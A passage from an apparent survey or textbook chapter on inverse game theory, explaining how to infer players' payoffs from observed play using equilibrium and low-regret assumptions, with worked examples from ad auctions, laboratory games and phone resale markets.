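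A still stronger assumption, that advertisers play the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest bids, gives a single value for B. Varian favours this equilibrium, in which each advertiser sets its bid so that it would earn the same as it does now if it narrowly overtook the advertiser above and had to pay that bid. For B, this means that (v − 40) × 100 equals (v − 20) × 60, so v is 70. The resulting prices are the same as in a VCG auction. A, the top bidder, has nobody to overtake, so the observer still learns only that A's value is at least 70.

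The same bids imply that B's value is between 20 and 120, between 20 and 70, or exactly 70, depending on which equilibrium the observer assumes. The calculation also magnifies errors. If B had bid 41 instead of 40, the estimate of 70 would have risen to 72.5, and it would have risen more if the two positions had received more similar numbers of clicks.

Unlike the formula for Game 1, Varian's condition can be shown to fail from the bidding data. It requires the cost of an extra click to rise towards the top of the page. The condition would fail if an advertiser paid 128 cents per extra click to be in the second position instead of the third, but could have had the additional clicks of the top position for 43 cents each. No value per click would make the second position the best choice, because an advertiser willing to pay 128 cents for an extra click would also pay 43. Only 13.3% of Nisan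 and Noti's laboratory auctions satisfied the inequalities with the original bids. Following Varian, they found the smallest adjustments to the bids that would satisfy the inequalities, and these were relatively small.

Varian's calculation treats each auction as if the advertisers had chosen their bids for it. Athey and Nekipelov (2010), in *A Structural Model of Sponsored Search Advertising Auctions*, point out that searches arrive faster than advertisers can change their bids. A standing bid therefore faces many different sets of rivals. If Q(b) is the expected number of clicks from a bid of b and TE(b) is the expected total expenditure, the advertiser wants to maximise v × Q(b) − TE(b). At the best bid,

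v = TE′(b) / Q′(b),

where the dashes stand for the rate of change as the bid rises. Suppose that a bid of 40 cents brings 500 clicks a week for $150, and that a bid of 41 cents would bring 505 clicks for $153.50. The average click costs 30 cents, but each of the five extra clicks costs 70. An advertiser who bids 40 must therefore value a click at about 70 cents, since a higher value would justify a higher bid.

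Both methods equate an advertiser's value with the cost of an extra click. Athey and Nekipelov's method has the advantage that rivals vary. Even an advertiser who usually comes top will sometimes lose the position, so the observer can estimate that advertiser's value too. But the method needs rates of change, which are hard to estimate. Nekipelov and colleagues report that the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of auctions when Q and TE are continuous but not necessarily smooth, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. Nisan and Noti had trouble estimating the rates of change, so they searched a grid of candidate values for the one that best explained the average bid.

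Search engines rank ads by quality as well as by bid. Kim and Pal (2024), in *Nonparametric estimation of sponsored search auctions and impact of Ad quality*, allow for this and for bidders who don't know one another's values. They show that observed bids still determine advertisers' values and the distribution of those values, and they estimate these distributions from Yahoo! data.

### Recovering whole tables of payoffs

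An auction's rules reduce the unknown payoffs to one number per bidder. Computer scientists working on inverse game theory study what payoffs an observer can recover in games more generally. They often assume a *correlated equilibrium*, which is weaker than Nash equilibrium because it lets players' actions depend on a shared signal, as drivers' actions depend on a traffic light. The signal gives each player a recommended action, and no player can gain by deviating from it.

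Given the frequencies of joint actions, these conditions are linear in the payoffs. In Game 1, we can treat the row player's actual choices as the recommendations. When the row player went Up, the column player went Left 64% of the time, so Up was the better choice only if x is at least 14.7. When the row player went Down, the column player went Left 69% of the time, so Down was the better choice only if x is at most 13.6. No x satisfies both conditions. The difference between 64% and 69% could easily be due to chance, but the exact equilibrium conditions don't allow for that.

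*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) avoids this problem by requiring only that predicted play be at least as rational as observed play. Waugh and colleagues assume that a player's payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome. For a driver, the features might be travel time, distance, fuel used and time spent stopped. They measure irrationality by how much a player could gain by following a rule such as "whenever you would go Up, go Down instead". This *internal regret* is stricter than the regret defined earlier, which considers only switching to one fixed action in every round. Since the observer doesn't know the weights, the predicted behaviour must have no more internal regret than the observed behaviour, whatever the weights are.

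Usually, many predictions meet this requirement. Waugh and colleagues choose the one with *maximum entropy*, which spreads probability over the outcomes as evenly as the requirement allows. They prove that no other qualifying prediction has a smaller worst-case error. The chosen prediction gives less probability to outcomes that would cause more regret, and the multipliers in its formula serve as estimates of the weights. The guarantees apply to predictions and regret, so they do not imply that the estimated weights are the true ones.

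In a simulated test, seven drivers each chose among four routes home, which gives over 16,000 possible outcomes. The drivers cared mostly about time and a little about fuel. After 16 observations, the method predicted their behaviour almost as well as it ever would. Counting how often each outcome occurred took about 10,000 observations to overtake it. The method could also predict what would happen if the city built a new highway, which counting can't do. Its prediction error was 3.1, compared with 4.2 for a standard statistical model, about 6.8 for uniform guessing and about 2.7 for the true behaviour. But Waugh and colleagues generated the drivers' choices from an approximate correlated equilibrium, so the test shows how well the method works when its main assumption roughly holds.

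With many players, listing the payoffs becomes impractical. Ten drivers with four routes each have over a million joint outcomes. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) therefore studies *succinct* games, in which a few numbers determine all the payoffs. In a traffic game, for instance, a driver's payoff may depend only on the delays on the roads they take, and each delay only on how many drivers use that road. If the observer knows this structure and the equilibrium, a linear program can compute payoffs consistent with both in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The program can also combine several games, such as traffic on days when different roads are closed.

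This makes it easier to find payoffs that explain a Nash equilibrium than to find the equilibrium itself, which is believed to be intractable even with two players. The program still needs a rule for choosing among the payoffs that fit. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require each player's parameters to add up to 1, which excludes a table of zeros. In some games a table of equal payoffs still passes, so they suggest adding another criterion, such as maximum entropy. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, instead choose the *incenter*, a central point of the set of payoffs that fit, to make the answer robust.

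If the observer doesn't know the structure, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove this by turning 3-SAT, a logic puzzle known to be NP-hard, into a problem about games. The puzzle gives a list of conditions such as "P is true, or Q is false, or R is true", and asks whether all of them can hold at once. Each condition becomes a game in which one of three players is linked to an extra player, and the observer has to work out which. Choosing the linked player means choosing which part of the condition holds. A player's payoffs are the same in every game, so they can't favour "true" in one game and "false" in another. An algorithm that could always find the links and payoffs would therefore solve the puzzle.

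### Limited data and imperfect play

Kuleshov and Schrijvers assume that the observer knows the equilibrium exactly. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas et al., 2025) also covers the case where the observer has only samples of behaviour. Its method alternates between finding the deviations that would gain the players most under the current payoff estimates and adjusting those estimates to shrink the gains. It runs in polynomial time if each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy and the gains from deviating are convex in the unknown parameters. Convexity ensures that repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce the gains leads to the lowest possible value. The method returns one set of parameters, even if many others fit.

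Barbara and colleagues ask how many rounds an observer needs to see to recover all the payoff tables that fit. They assume that two players have n actions each, that payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and that every round is an independent draw from the same pair of mixed strategies. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every table in the true set is within ε of a table in the estimated set, and vice versa.

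For exact equilibria, no fixed number of rounds is always enough, because the observer may miss a very rare action that would have shrunk the set. Suppose instead that the players take every action either never or with probability at least π. The number of rounds needed in the worst case is then at least of the order of

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The first part is the number of rounds needed to see the rare actions. An action with a probability of 1% takes about 300 rounds to appear at least once with 95% probability. The second part is the number of rounds needed to estimate the frequencies, which quadruples when the error ε is halved. If the players are only in an approximate equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than α by deviating, the observer doesn't need a minimum probability. But the number of rounds can then grow in proportion to 1/α, so the observer may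 need more rounds when play is closer to equilibrium. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on their rates by more than a constant factor. However, the assumption that rounds are independent is strong because it excludes players who learn or react to the previous round.

Players may also make mistakes, or the observer may record their actions inaccurately. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) presents a method that allows for such errors. It chooses the payoffs that minimise the *suboptimality loss*, which is the sum of what each player could have gained by best-responding to the others' observed actions, averaged over the observations. This loss is convex if the payoffs are linear in the unknown parameters. Minimising it requires calculating only best responses, which is often much easier than finding an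 equilibrium.

An older approach, based on *variational inequalities*, looks at slopes. If a firm's output is a best response and the firm could produce either more or less, a tiny change in output should leave its profit unchanged. Feik and colleagues prove that

(μ − L/2) × prediction error ≤ suboptimality loss ≤ slope-based loss.

The prediction error is the squared distance between the observed actions and the nearest equilibrium under the estimated payoffs. L limits how quickly the slope of a player's payoff changes with their own action, and μ measures how strongly the game as a whole pushes play towards a single equilibrium. This bound guarantees that a small suboptimality loss gives a small prediction error only if μ is greater than L/2.

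Feik and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 simulated games in which 20 firms chose how much to sell in seven markets. Both predicted almost perfectly from accurate data. Once errors in the data exceeded about 5% of the size of the firms' actions, the slope-based predictions quickly became much worse, while those based on the suboptimality loss worsened gradually. When the data were noisy, adding observations made the slope-based predictions worse. The slope-based method can reconcile contradictory observations by estimating payoffs so flat that almost any action looks acceptable, as it would if all payoffs were zero.

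This advantage does not extend to Game 1, where a player's expected payoff is linear in the probability of choosing Up, which makes the two losses identical. Feik and colleagues also warn that payoffs that predict perfectly may still be wrong.

### When the game has several equilibria

Inversion can still work when a game has several equilibria. If the players stay in one equilibrium, the observer can check whether each player best-responds to the others' recorded behaviour without knowing what other equilibria exist. But the inferred payoffs can be wrong if the record mixes equilibria. Suppose that two manufacturers each earn 1 if both fit plug A, 3 if both fit plug B, and nothing if their plugs don't match. They have settled on A in half of the countries where they compete and on B in the other half. An observer who pools the countries sees each firm choose A half the time. If the observer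 assumes that this is a single equilibrium with independent mixing, they will infer that each firm is indifferent between the plugs and therefore that A and B are equally profitable, when B is actually three times as profitable.

An observer could catch this particular mistake from the joint record, because firms that mixed independently would mismatch half the time. Assuming a correlated equilibrium also avoids it, since both firms can use a shared signal to choose the same plug. But the observer then learns only that matching is at least as good as not matching, not which plug is more profitable.

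Multiple equilibria are a bigger problem when the observer computes an equilibrium for each candidate value and compares it with the data, as Yahoo! did when it set its reserve prices, because the observer has to choose which equilibrium to compute. As the example of advertiser B showed, that choice can matter more than the data. Varian defends the lowest-bid equilibrium as a reasonable way for advertisers to behave in practice, but this is a psychological argument that doesn't follow from equilibrium. Borgers, Cox and colleagues (2013), in *Equilibrium bids in sponsored search auctions*, make fewer assumptions about advertisers' preferences and find that their model generally has several Nash equilibria. Their analysis of bids also suggests that what an advertiser would pay for a click depends on the ad's position. If so, an advertiser may not have the single value per click that Varian's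 method estimates.

Repeating a game can add equilibria that rely on threats. Nekipelov and colleagues note that economists studying games over time usually consider only one kind of equilibrium, such as *Markov perfect equilibrium*, in which players respond only to the current state of the game and not to how it arose. Even an observer who knows the payoffs exactly may need such a restriction to predict what will happen after the rules change.

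### When play has not settled

Inversion also assumes that the players have already learned what to expect from one another. Suppose that the column player in Game 1 had gone Left in 50% of the first hundred rounds and 86% of the last hundred. The average would still be 68% and the estimate of x still 13.7, but the first half alone would give 19 and the second half 10.6. A row player with a fixed x can't have been indifferent in both halves, so at least one of these two estimates must be wrong, and we couldn't tell that from the average frequency.

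An observer can discard the early rounds as practice, as Nisan and Noti did in one of their checks, but this helps only if play eventually settles. Nekipelov and colleagues point out that in search advertising, advertisers keep adding and removing ads, the popularity of search terms changes, and the platform constantly runs experiments. In data from Microsoft's search auctions, they found that each advertiser's bids were close to a best response on some listings but far from one on a large share of the others, as if the advertisers were still learning.

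## Assuming low regret: the set of values that fit the play

An advertiser who is still learning will make some bad bids, but over a few thousand auctions she should do about as well as if she had picked one good bid and kept it. Nekipelov and colleagues infer values from this assumption. Players must understand the rules and end up with little regret, but they don't have to be in equilibrium or predict their opponents correctly.

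For a candidate value v and an error level ε, the observer checks whether the player's regret would have been at most ε. With the player's own action in round t written aᵗ and the others' actions a₋ᵗ, this means that

(1/T) × Σₜ [u(a′, a₋ᵗ; v) − u(aᵗ, a₋ᵗ; v)] ≤ ε

for every fixed action a′. The *rationalizable set* contains every pair (v, ε) that passes. The observer treats ε as a second unknown because nobody has told them how well the player learned. To say anything about v alone, they have to decide how much regret is believable.

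Low regret is a weaker assumption than equilibrium. If the players are in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every round, no fixed action does better on average, so over many rounds regret will be close to zero or below. But players can also have low regret without being in equilibrium. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example in which two players play a version of rock-paper-scissors where both lose heavily when they tie. Each always plays the best response to the other's previous move. They cycle through the same six combinations of moves forever, but neither has any regret, because they never tie and any fixed move would have tied a third of the time.

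Hartline also states that no player has positive regret if and only if the recorded frequencies form a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint pattern of play in which nobody would gain by committing beforehand to one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and so are many patterns that are neither.

Low regret is also fairly easy to achieve. A program can do it by favoring actions that would have performed better so far, without knowing its opponents' payoffs. People may achieve it too. Melo (2025) proves in *Learning in Random Utility Models via Online Decision Problems* that regret vanishes under many standard models of noisy choice if people judge each option by its accumulated past payoffs.

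### From bids to an interval of values

In an advertising auction, the inequality becomes very simple. The advertiser's payoff is v times her clicks, minus what she pays. Let ΔP(b′) be the change in her average clicks per round if she had bid b′ throughout, and ΔC(b′) the change in her average cost. The switch would have brought her v × ΔP(b′) in extra value for ΔC(b′) in extra payments, so her regret is at most ε if

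v × ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε

for every alternative bid b′. The platform can calculate ΔP and ΔC by rerunning its own auctions with her bid changed, and v and ε are the only unknowns.

If a bid would have brought more clicks, dividing by ΔP gives an upper limit on v. The advertiser didn't buy those extra clicks, so they can't have been worth much more than they would have cost. If the bid would have brought fewer clicks, ΔP is negative, so dividing by it flips the inequality and gives a lower limit. Suppose an advertiser's changing bids brought her 500 clicks a week for $150, and we compare that result with just two fixed bids.

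| Fixed bid | Clicks per week | Cost per week | Limit on her value per click |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 cents | 420 | $110 | at least 50 cents − ε/80 |
| 50 cents | 550 | $190 | at most 80 cents + ε/50 |

At 30 cents she would have saved $40 and lost 80 clicks, which is 50 cents for each lost click. At 50 cents she would have paid $40 more for 50 extra clicks, or 80 cents each. If she had no regret, her value is between 50 and 80 cents. If we allow a regret of up to $4 a week, the interval widens to between 45 and 88 cents. Regret can also be negative, and assuming that it is narrows the interval. If her value is about 61 or 62 cents, she did roughly $9 a week better than she would have with either fixed bid. Comparing more bids would add more limits on her value, which could narrow the interval but not widen it.

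The equilibrium methods use similar reasoning, since they also equate an advertiser's value with the price of an extra click. But they look at tiny changes around a bid assumed to be optimal, while this method compares the advertiser's whole record with every fixed bid and allows the advertiser to do worse than the best of them.

For each b′, the pairs (v, ε) that pass lie on one side of a straight line. The rationalizable set contains the pairs that pass for every b′, so it is convex, meaning that if two pairs are in the set, every pair on the straight line between them is too. The values allowed at a given ε therefore form a single interval, which grows as ε does. The set is also easy to compute, because for each ε the observer only has to find the largest lower limit and the smallest upper limit on the value. Nekipelov and colleagues warn that in other games, where payoffs depend on the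 unknown in more complicated ways, the set can have any shape.

A search engine runs so many auctions that rerunning all of them for every possible bid may be impractical, so the observer may work from a sample. Nekipelov and colleagues show how quickly the estimated set approaches the true one as the number of sampled auctions, N, increases. They measure the error by the *Hausdorff distance*, the furthest that any point in either set lies from the other set. To get a bounded set, they rule out negative values and put a cap on ε. They also assume that extra clicks get more expensive as the bid rises. If there is a limit to how steeply cost rises with clicks (the *Lipschitz* case), the error shrinks at least as fast as

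(log N / N)^(1/3).

The rate under equilibrium was N^(−1/3), so dropping the equilibrium assumption slows convergence only by a factor of the cube root of log N, which is about 2.4 for a million auctions. If cost is a smoother function of clicks, convergence is faster, and the exponent moves from −1/3 towards −1/2.

These rates describe only sampling error. As Hartline points out, an observer who can rerun every auction knows the rationalizable set for that record exactly, without estimation. But the interval at a given ε still has a width that a larger sample doesn't remove.

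### The range for x in Game 1

In Game 1, the row player has two fixed alternatives. Always playing Down would have changed only the rounds in which they chose Up. They would have received 9 instead of x in 7% of rounds and 10 instead of 0 in another 4%, a gain of 1.03 − 0.07x per round. Always playing Up would have changed the rounds in which they chose Down, for a gain of 0.61x − 8.29. So the pair (x, ε) is in the rationalizable set if

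1.03 − 0.07x ≤ ε and 0.61x − 8.29 ≤ ε.

If ε is zero, x would have to be at least 14.7 and at most 13.6, the same contradiction that arose earlier from assuming an exact correlated equilibrium. Allowing some regret resolves it.

| Regret allowed (ε) | Lowest x | Highest x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| about 0.07 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| 0.12 | 13.0 | 13.8 |
| 0.33 | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| 1.03 | 0 | 15.3 |

The first row gives the *min-regret estimate*, the value under which the observed play has the least regret. It is 13.7, the same as the Nash equilibrium estimate. As x rises, the gain from always playing Down falls and the gain from always playing Up increases, so regret, which is the larger of the two, is smallest where they are equal. At that point the two fixed actions have the same payoff against the column player's recorded choices, which is the equation that the equilibrium method solves. Nisan and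 Noti note that the two estimates agree in all of these two-by-two games, but not in games generally. In their tests they considered only whole numbers, which moves the min-regret estimate to 13, where regret is 0.12, compared with 0.25 at 14.

In Game 1, the weaker assumption thus doesn't help an observer who wants a single number, but it does show how confident they can be about each end of the interval for x. As the observer allows more regret, the lower end moves almost nine times as fast as the upper end, because the row player seldom chose Up. If x is 12 rather than 13, each choice of Up against Left was worse by 1, but this happened in only 7 of every 100 rounds. If x is 15 rather than 14, the player missed out on an extra 1 each time they chose Down against Left, which happened in 61 of every 100 rounds. The same increase in allowed regret therefore lowers the bottom of the interval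 much more than it raises the top.

At the true value of 10, the row player earned 8.99 per round and would have earned 9.32 by always playing Down, a regret of 0.33, or about 3.5% of what they could have earned. That seems like an ordinary amount of carelessness, but an observer who accepted only values with regret up to 0.12 would have ruled out the true value. Accepting regret up to 0.33 would have included it only at the edge of the interval. The shape of the set may be a reason to favor lower values of x, which the quantal regret method does by weighting each value according to its regret.

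Theoretical bounds on regret are little help in choosing ε for a record this short. Hartline proves that a standard learning program choosing among k actions over n rounds, with payoffs between 0 and h, has expected regret of at most 2h × √(ln k / n). With two actions and 200 rounds, this is about 12% of the payoff range. If the row player's regret was only just within that bound, x could be anything from 0 to about 17. The bound holds even for the worst sequence of opponents' actions, and regret in real play is usually lower, but an observer who wants a narrower range has to justify it with other evidence about how carefully people play.

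### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues tried the method on a week of data from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They chose nine advertisers from one industry who changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, because these were the most likely to be using bidding programs. Each advertiser had many *listings* (individual ads with their own bids), and the researchers estimated a separate value for each. Because bids come in whole cents, they could check every alternative bid up to a maximum.

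To summarise so many sets, they took one point from each. A regret of a cent per auction may be trivial on one listing and large on another, so they measured regret as a share of the payoff from the best fixed bid, and chose the value that made this share smallest. They call this minimum share the smallest *multiplicative error*. An error of 0.4 means that the advertiser earned 40% less than the best fixed bid would have earned her, even under the value that minimises the error.

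About 30% of a typical account's listings had an error that was negative or almost zero. On the other 70%, errors were spread fairly evenly from zero up to about 0.4. Nekipelov and colleagues think advertisers were still learning on this second group, and two listings they examined in detail support that view. Bids were fairly stable on the listing with less regret but climbed during the week on the other, as if the advertiser were experimenting. However, a listing would also show regret if its value had changed during the week, or if the advertiser cared about something other than clicks, such as staying within a budget. We can't tell from these errors alone which of these happened.

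The average bid on a listing was typically around 60% of the inferred value. This gap is plausible, because advertisers in this type of auction have a reason to bid less than a click is worth to them. Listings with larger errors tended to have bids further below their inferred values, though the correlation was weak.

Nobody outside the companies knew what a click was worth to these advertisers, so the accuracy of the inferred values could not be checked. The study shows only that the method can run on real data and give plausible answers. The 60% figure also depends on the rule for choosing a point. When regret is positive, measuring it as a share of the payoff tends to favour higher values, because a more valuable click raises the advertiser's whole payoff and the same loss becomes a smaller share of it. The bids then look lower relative to the inferred values. Nisan and Noti later compared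 the two rules in laboratory auctions of the same type, where they had assigned the players values of 21 to 45 coins. The typical error was 11.1 coins for relative regret and 8.0 for ordinary regret. I would treat the 60% as a rough indication at best.

### Costs that change from round to round

A shop that resells used phones pays a different amount for each one, so it has no single fixed value to infer. *Estimation of Games under No Regret* (Lomys and Magnolfi, 2024) extends the approach to such cases, where players receive new private information in every round, such as the cost of the phone they are about to price. It assumes that regret vanishes in the long run for each possible cost separately. A seller could not have earned noticeably more by charging one fixed price for all the phones that cost it $400, and the same holds for the phones that cost $450.

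The observer sees the prices but not the costs, and wants to infer the distribution of costs. Lomys and Magnolfi prove that regret vanishes in this sense if and only if the long-run frequencies of actions, private information and market conditions approach the set of *Bayes coarse correlated equilibria*. These are coarse correlated equilibria in which the private information has the right distribution and no player can gain by switching to a fixed action given their own information. For each candidate distribution of costs, a computer can search for a way of matching costs to the observed prices that leaves the sellers with low enough regret. If there is none, the observer rejects the candidate.

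Play may drift within the set of equilibria forever without approaching any one of them, so the observer generally gets a set of possible cost distributions rather than one. Nekipelov and colleagues estimate the error level along with the payoffs, but Lomys and Magnolfi take it from theorems about how quickly regret-minimising programs learn. They then use it to construct a range that contains the truth with a chosen probability.

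The resulting range can be wider than necessary. In one simulation, two sellers chose among five prices between 4 and 8, and their costs had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. After 500,000 rounds, the method still couldn't rule out a standard deviation of 9. After 4 million, it put the mean between 2.83 and 3.15 and the standard deviation between 0.83 and 1.61. The ranges were this wide mainly because the theorems cover the worst case, while the simulated sellers' regret averaged about a tenth of the worst-case level. When Lomys and Magnolfi used the sellers' actual regrets, 100,000 rounds were enough for a precise estimate. An observer of real sellers can't measure those regrets without already knowing the costs, but might be able to estimate them from simulations of similar markets.

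They also applied the method to Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones, using listings from July to December 2023. They focused on the two largest sellers, who made thousands of pricing decisions and seemed the most likely to use pricing software. To compare different phones, they measured each price and cost relative to what another reseller, Decluttr, charged for the same model. The two sellers' estimated costs were about $56 to $91 below Decluttr's prices on average, which implies that they earned an average of $21 to $51 per phone. For one popular iPhone 13 model, they earned an estimated $29 to $69 per phone, compared with $82 to $136 for Gazelle, a company that buys and resells phones itself.

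As with Bing, there were no cost records to check these figures against. The researchers also assumed more than low regret, including that costs follow a bell-shaped distribution and that no single seller could influence the market. The results changed little when they relaxed some of their other assumptions, such as that sellers could work out what they would have earned at different prices.

### Predicting actions without settling on a value

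A platform about to change its auction rules may care more about what advertisers will do next than about what a click is worth. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019), a study by researchers at Google, addresses this prediction problem. In its model, an advertiser chooses one of k options in each round. Everyone can see what each option currently costs, but only the advertiser sees its value to her. The observer knows a limit on her total regret and tracks which combinations of values are consistent with her choices so far. In each round, the observer predicts the option that would be best under the largest share of those combinations. Every wrong prediction rules out some of them.

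Alaei and colleagues judge predictions by how much the advertiser would lose by following them, not by how many are correct, because her choice between two options with identical costs and values would be impossible to predict. If her own total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), the predictions have a total regret of at most the order of k⁴ × (f(T) + 1) × log T. Regret is stricter here than elsewhere in this section because it is measured against the best option in every round, not against one fixed option. The guarantee is weak when there are many options, because doubling the number of possible bids multiplies the k⁴ factor, and so the bound, by 16. But the result shows that an observer can sometimes predict behaviour well without learning the values behind it.

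Hartline describes a further use, in which a regulator examines sellers' pricing data for signs that their programs are keeping prices above the competitive level. This requires extending the method to cases where the data don't show what a different price would have earned. The regulator can estimate those earnings if the programs sometimes try other prices at random and the regulator knows how often.

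### What the calculation holds fixed

The regret calculation assumes that each player's value stays the same throughout the record. An experimenter can guarantee this in a laboratory, but in an ad auction, a click is worth much more to a florist in the week before Valentine's Day. If she raises her bids that week and lowers them afterwards, an observer looking for a single value may conclude that she bids erratically, or settle on a value that was wrong in both periods. Nekipelov and colleagues found a few listings on which advertisers seemed to bid more than a click was worth, and suggest that a change in value might explain these bids.

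Regret also compares a player's results with those of the best fixed action. Nekipelov and colleagues justify this by assuming that players choose without knowing what their opponents will do or what conditions they will face in that round. A player who does know something about either can beat every fixed action without playing well. If an advertiser's rivals usually run out of money by evening, for example, she can beat every fixed bid just by bidding less at night, even if her daytime bids are poor. Her regret is then low under many different values, so the observer can't rule them out.

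Internal regret is a stricter measure. It compares a player's payoff with what they would have earned by switching to another action every time they played a given one. Hartline notes that the values consistent with low internal regret are a subset of those consistent with low regret against fixed actions. In the 2021 version of *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, Lomys, Magnolfi and Roncoroni used internal regret, which leads to correlated equilibrium instead of coarse correlated equilibrium but requires a stronger assumption about how well the players learn.

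The most easily overlooked assumption is that the opponents would not have reacted to a different action. Hartline calls the standard learning problem *stateless*, meaning that an action affects only the current round's payoff. This assumption is reasonable for the subjects in Game 1, because the experimenters rematched them at random within groups of eight after every round, which made it hard to punish or reward a specific player. It is less obviously reasonable on Bing, where a rival's bidding program might respond to a new bid within the hour. Lomys and Magnolfi recommend their own method mainly for markets with many sellers, because when there are only a few large sellers, they might be colluding.

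The two petrol stations that both charged 1.70 show how wrong the inferred values can be. Suppose they split the customers equally, and an observer doesn't know what petrol costs them. Since a station could apparently have won every customer by charging 1.69, its record is free of regret only if those extra customers would have brought in almost no profit, which requires a cost of between 1.68 and 1.70 a litre. The true cost is 1.50, so the observer would conclude that the stations make at most 2 cents a litre when they actually make 20.

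## Quantal regret: averaging over values instead of picking one

Picking the value with the least regret gives 13.7 for Game 1, although the true payoff was 10. Nisan and Noti instead average all the candidate values, giving less weight to those that imply more regret. The name *quantal regret* echoes the "quantal response" models of noisy choice, in which people choose better actions more often but not always.

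The method assumes only that players are more likely to produce sequences of actions with lower regret. They need not be in equilibrium or keep their regret below a particular level. Their patience is irrelevant, because regret is calculated with the other players' actions held fixed. For the two petrol stations that both charged 1.70, the method still gives more weight to a cost of 1.69 a litre than to the true cost of 1.50, unless the observer favoured 1.50 from the start.

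Let p(v) be the weight the observer gives to a value v before looking at the record (the *prior*), and regret(v) the regret of the recorded play if the player's value is v. The estimate is

v̂ = Σ v × p(v) × exp(−λ × regret(v)) / Σ p(v) × exp(−λ × regret(v)),

where both sums run over all the candidate values and λ is a positive number that sets how heavily regret counts against a value. To calculate it, the observer lists candidate values on an evenly spaced grid, works out the regret under each, chooses λ, and takes the weighted average. A standard learning program, as Hartline describes it, chooses actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their past payoffs. Here the observer does something similar with values.

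The same method works for auctions and for any other game in which the observer can calculate regret. It becomes slow when many payoffs are unknown. With 23 candidate values per payoff, one unknown payoff requires 23 regret calculations, and four require about 280,000.

### The estimate for Game 1

The smallest and largest payoffs in the twelve games of this experiment were 0 and 22, and Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, used that range with equal prior weights. The row player's regret in Game 1 is the larger of the gains from always playing Down and from always playing Up:

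regret(x) = max(1.03 − 0.07x, 0.61x − 8.29).

With λ = 3 and whole-number candidates, some of the weights are as follows.

| x | Regret | Weight, exp(−3 × regret) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 13 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 3.91 | 0.00001 |

The weighted average of all 23 candidates is about 10.2, close to the true value of 10. Noti's grid, which has steps of 0.01, also gives 10.2.

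The average is near 10 because regret rises by 0.61 per unit of x above its minimum but by only 0.07 per unit below it, not because any single candidate near 10 has an especially large weight. At λ = 3, the weight falls by 84% with each unit above the minimum and by 19% with each unit below it, so candidates of 13 and below hold 86% of the total weight.

This lopsidedness fits how people make mistakes. If x is 10, the row player should have avoided Up, but choosing it occasionally cost little. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, paid their student volunteers 1.6 euro cents per point, so a regret of 0.33 points came to about half a cent a round, or roughly one euro over 200 rounds. Average earnings were about 24 euros. If x were 17, regret would be 2.08 points a round, or more than six euros over the session, a loss people tend to notice.

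Unlike the equilibrium estimate, the quantal regret estimate also depends on the row player's own choices. If the row player had played Up in 60% of rounds against the same column player, the estimate would have risen to about 14.

The session in the example was fairly typical. Selten and Chmura report that, across the twelve groups that played Game 1, column players chose Left in 69% of rounds on average and row players chose Up in 7.9%. If the two sides chose independently, these frequencies give an equilibrium estimate of 13.5 and a quantal regret estimate of about 9.3. Quantal regret is still much more accurate, but its estimate in the example was within 0.2 of the true value partly by luck.

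### Choosing λ

When λ is near 0, regret hardly affects the estimate, which is the prior mean (the average of the candidates before looking at the record). When λ is very large, only the candidate with the least regret keeps any weight, which gives the min-regret estimate. In Game 1, the estimate does not move steadily from the prior mean to the min-regret estimate as λ increases.

| λ | Estimate of x |
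| --- | --- |
| near 0 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 8.9 |
| 2.64 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 12.3 |
| very large | 13.0 |

A small λ removes most of the candidates above 14, because their regret is so high, but barely affects the low ones. The average therefore drops at first, then rises again once λ is large enough to penalise the low candidates too.

Nisan and Noti's rule of thumb gives λ = 3 for these games. If regret followed an exponential distribution with that rate, it would average a third of a point per round, which is almost exactly the row player's regret in the example. Noti also estimated λ for each of the twelve games by fitting it to the regrets people had shown in the other eleven. The twelve estimates averaged 2.64, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and using them did not change her results. This supports using λ = 3 for Bonn students playing small games. But she needed the true payoffs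 to measure those regrets, and an observer in the field doesn't know them.

An observer also cannot reuse λ = 3 in another setting, because λ has to shrink as the scale of the payoffs grows. If the payoffs were measured in euro cents instead of points, the same λ would be about 1.9.

### The Bayesian argument and its weak step

Nisan and Noti give a Bayesian justification for the formula. Suppose that a player with value v produces any particular sequence of actions with probability

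exp(−λ × regret) / Z(v),

where Z(v) adds up exp(−λ × regret) over every sequence the player could have produced, so that the probabilities sum to 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of v given the record is then proportional to p(v) × exp(−λ × regret(v)) / Z(v). If Z is the same for every value, it cancels. The quantal regret estimate is then the average of v under these probabilities, which is also the guess with the smallest expected squared error.

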